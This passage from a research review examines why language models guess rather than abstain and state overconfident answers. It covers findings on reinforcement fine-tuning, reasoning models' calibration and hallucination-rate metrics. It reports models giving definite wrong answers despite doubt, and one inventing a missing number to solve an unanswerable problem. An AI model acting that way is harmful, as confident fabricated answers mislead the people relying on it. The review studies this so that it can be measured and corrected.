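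The reasoning models often expressed doubt while reasoning and then gave a definite answer. In some *AbstentionBench* cases, s1.1 invented a missing number and solved the resulting problem. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. A system prompt that described when to abstain raised recall in both kinds of model, so the models fail to abstain partly because they don't treat it as an option.

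Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, provide the clearest evidence that the reward matters. They trained four models with PPO on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, but this reply was never rewarded because all the problems had answers. After training, all four models refused unanswerable questions less often. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterward.

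They then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable versions, on which only "I don't know" earned a point. Each cell shows the refusal rate after ordinary training, then after training with the mixture:

| Unanswerable test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 1% → 81% | 8% → 85% | 0% → 79% |
| Competition problems | 1% → 73% | 2% → 90% | 0% → 75% |
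| Factual questions | 1% → 94% | 9% → 99% | 1% → 70% |

The fourth model, with 1.5 billion parameters, barely improved on the mathematics tests until unanswerable problems made up 30% of the training data.

The reward was either 0 or 1 in both versions, so its bounds can't explain the difference. The versions differed in whether refusing could ever earn a 1. Accuracy on answerable math problems fell by up to 5 points on most tests and by up to 10 on a set of 40 competition problems.

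With this mixture, refusing earns a point only if the question is unanswerable, so a model that recognizes a complete but very hard problem still does better by guessing. The mixture therefore doesn't teach a model to abstain whenever it is unsure. The high refusal rates on factual questions are also ambiguous, because all of the answerable test questions were mathematics. A model that had learned to refuse every factual question would have done equally well.

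### Reasoning models that state their confidence better

In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) reached a more favorable conclusion. They compared six reasoning models, built on four underlying models with about 32 billion parameters each, with ordinary chat versions of the same underlying models. The models had to reason about the question, then about their confidence, and then choose one of ten confidence ranges. In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on all three metrics (ECE, AUROC and the Brier score).

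On NonambigQA, a set of factual questions, the reasoning version of GLM-4 had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the chat version (0.21 against 0.25), even though it answered fewer questions correctly (57% against 64%). Higher accuracy therefore doesn't explain its better calibration.

Yoon and colleagues then edited the reasoning of one model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and had it state its confidence again. On TriviaQA, accuracy stayed between 70% and 73%, while calibration changed considerably:

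| Reasoning the model could see | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| Without the part about its confidence | 0.06 | 0.76 |
| Without phrases such as "maybe" | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| None | 0.15 | 0.69 |

Considering alternatives appears to help most. In a further test that supports this, the researchers put three examples of such reasoning into the prompt of GLM-4's chat version, and its ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.15 to 0.03. They hadn't changed the model's parameters, so no reward could have caused the improvement.

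The study therefore shows that a model trained to reason can be better calibrated than a chat model, but it doesn't show that the training reward caused the difference, and it doesn't compare reasoning models with pretrained ones. R1-Distill-Qwen, like the distilled Llama model in *AbstentionBench*, was trained on DeepSeek R1's written reasoning. The two studies' results seem to conflict on the effect of this training, but they measured different things. A model may express uncertainty in its reasoning and still give a definite answer by default, then use that same uncertainty when asked for a numerical confidence.

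In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on five datasets. The models often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers, and more reasoning made them more overconfident, especially on the questions they got wrong. Yoon and colleagues had earlier found that calibration improved as a model reasoned normally, but that forcing it to continue past its usual stopping point did not necessarily help.

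Part of the increase in confidence on wrong answers could come from a change in which questions the models got wrong. If more reasoning fixes the mistakes a model was unsure about, the remaining mistakes will have higher average confidence even if its confidence on each question stays the same.

Mei and colleagues also had a model look for flaws in the reasoning behind an answer and then state its confidence again. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They tested only reasoning models and did not compare them with earlier versions, so the results don't show which part of training made the models overconfident.

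### Guessing instead of abstaining

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often current models guess on a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. The firm takes the questions a model failed to answer correctly and calculates the share that the model answered wrongly instead of abstaining.

The firm's hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers and abstentions, not the share of all answers that are wrong. Suppose one model gets 500 of 1,000 questions right, gets 250 wrong and abstains on 250, while another gets 900 right, gets 50 wrong and abstains on 50. Both have a rate of 50%, although the first gives five times as many wrong answers.

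The rate doesn't measure stated confidence either. A model that answered every question and gave a perfectly calibrated probability with each answer would have a rate of 100%. A model that abstained on most of the questions it couldn't answer and claimed certainty on every other question would have a low rate but still be overconfident.

Training rewards can change this rate greatly. In Wei and colleagues' experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where every reward was between −1 and 1, the same calculation gives over 99% when abstaining earned −1 and 32% when it earned 0.5. But a prompt can have a similar effect. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini's rate was 25% with the plain question and 98% when the prompt told it to guess. So we can't tell from the rate alone how much of a model's guessing comes from its training rewards. It would be much more informative to have calibration plots for the same model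 after each training stage, like the pair OpenAI published for GPT-4 but more detailed.

### Other explanations for overconfidence

Overconfidence may come from the text that models imitate rather than from the reward. If people or other models wrote the supervised examples in a confident style, a model can learn that style without learning when it is justified. The drops in abstention after training on written reasoning fit this explanation. But supervised training made Yaldiz and colleagues' models better calibrated. Those models learned from single correct labels, not long written answers, which also teach tone. They probably improved because log loss on such labels rewards matching how often each label is right.

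In RLHF, another possible cause is a grader that gives confident answers higher scores, as Leng and colleagues found in the reward models they tested. This bias can't explain the results of Damani and colleagues or of Shi and colleagues, because their rewards depended on whether answers matched known solutions, not on tone.

Reinforcement learning can also concentrate a model's probability on fewer answers. Suppose a model gives its most common answer to a question in 60% of samples, and that answer is right 60% of the time on questions like it. If training raises the share to 95% without changing which answer is most common, the model becomes 35 points overconfident when confidence is measured by repeated sampling, though its stated confidence may not change. This would help explain why Tian and colleagues found stated confidence better calibrated than repeated sampling. A correctness-only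 reward encourages this concentration because it favors giving the likeliest answer, not because it has a ceiling.

Written reasoning can improve calibration on one measure of confidence and worsen it on another. It can improve the confidence a model states, but it makes the final answer's token probability nearly useless when the model is only copying a conclusion it has already written. In Nakkiran and colleagues' tests, it also made pretrained models poorly calibrated when confidence was measured by repeated sampling. Comparing a reasoning model with one that answers directly may therefore show better or worse calibration depending on the measure, even if both models received the same reward.

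Finally, differences in calibration may come from the questions. With the same prompt, GPT-4's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.02 on TriviaQA and 0.35 on TruthfulQA. That gap is larger than any change in ECE that Damani and colleagues measured after correctness-only training. A developer who switches to a harder benchmark can therefore see overconfidence rise sharply without changing the model.
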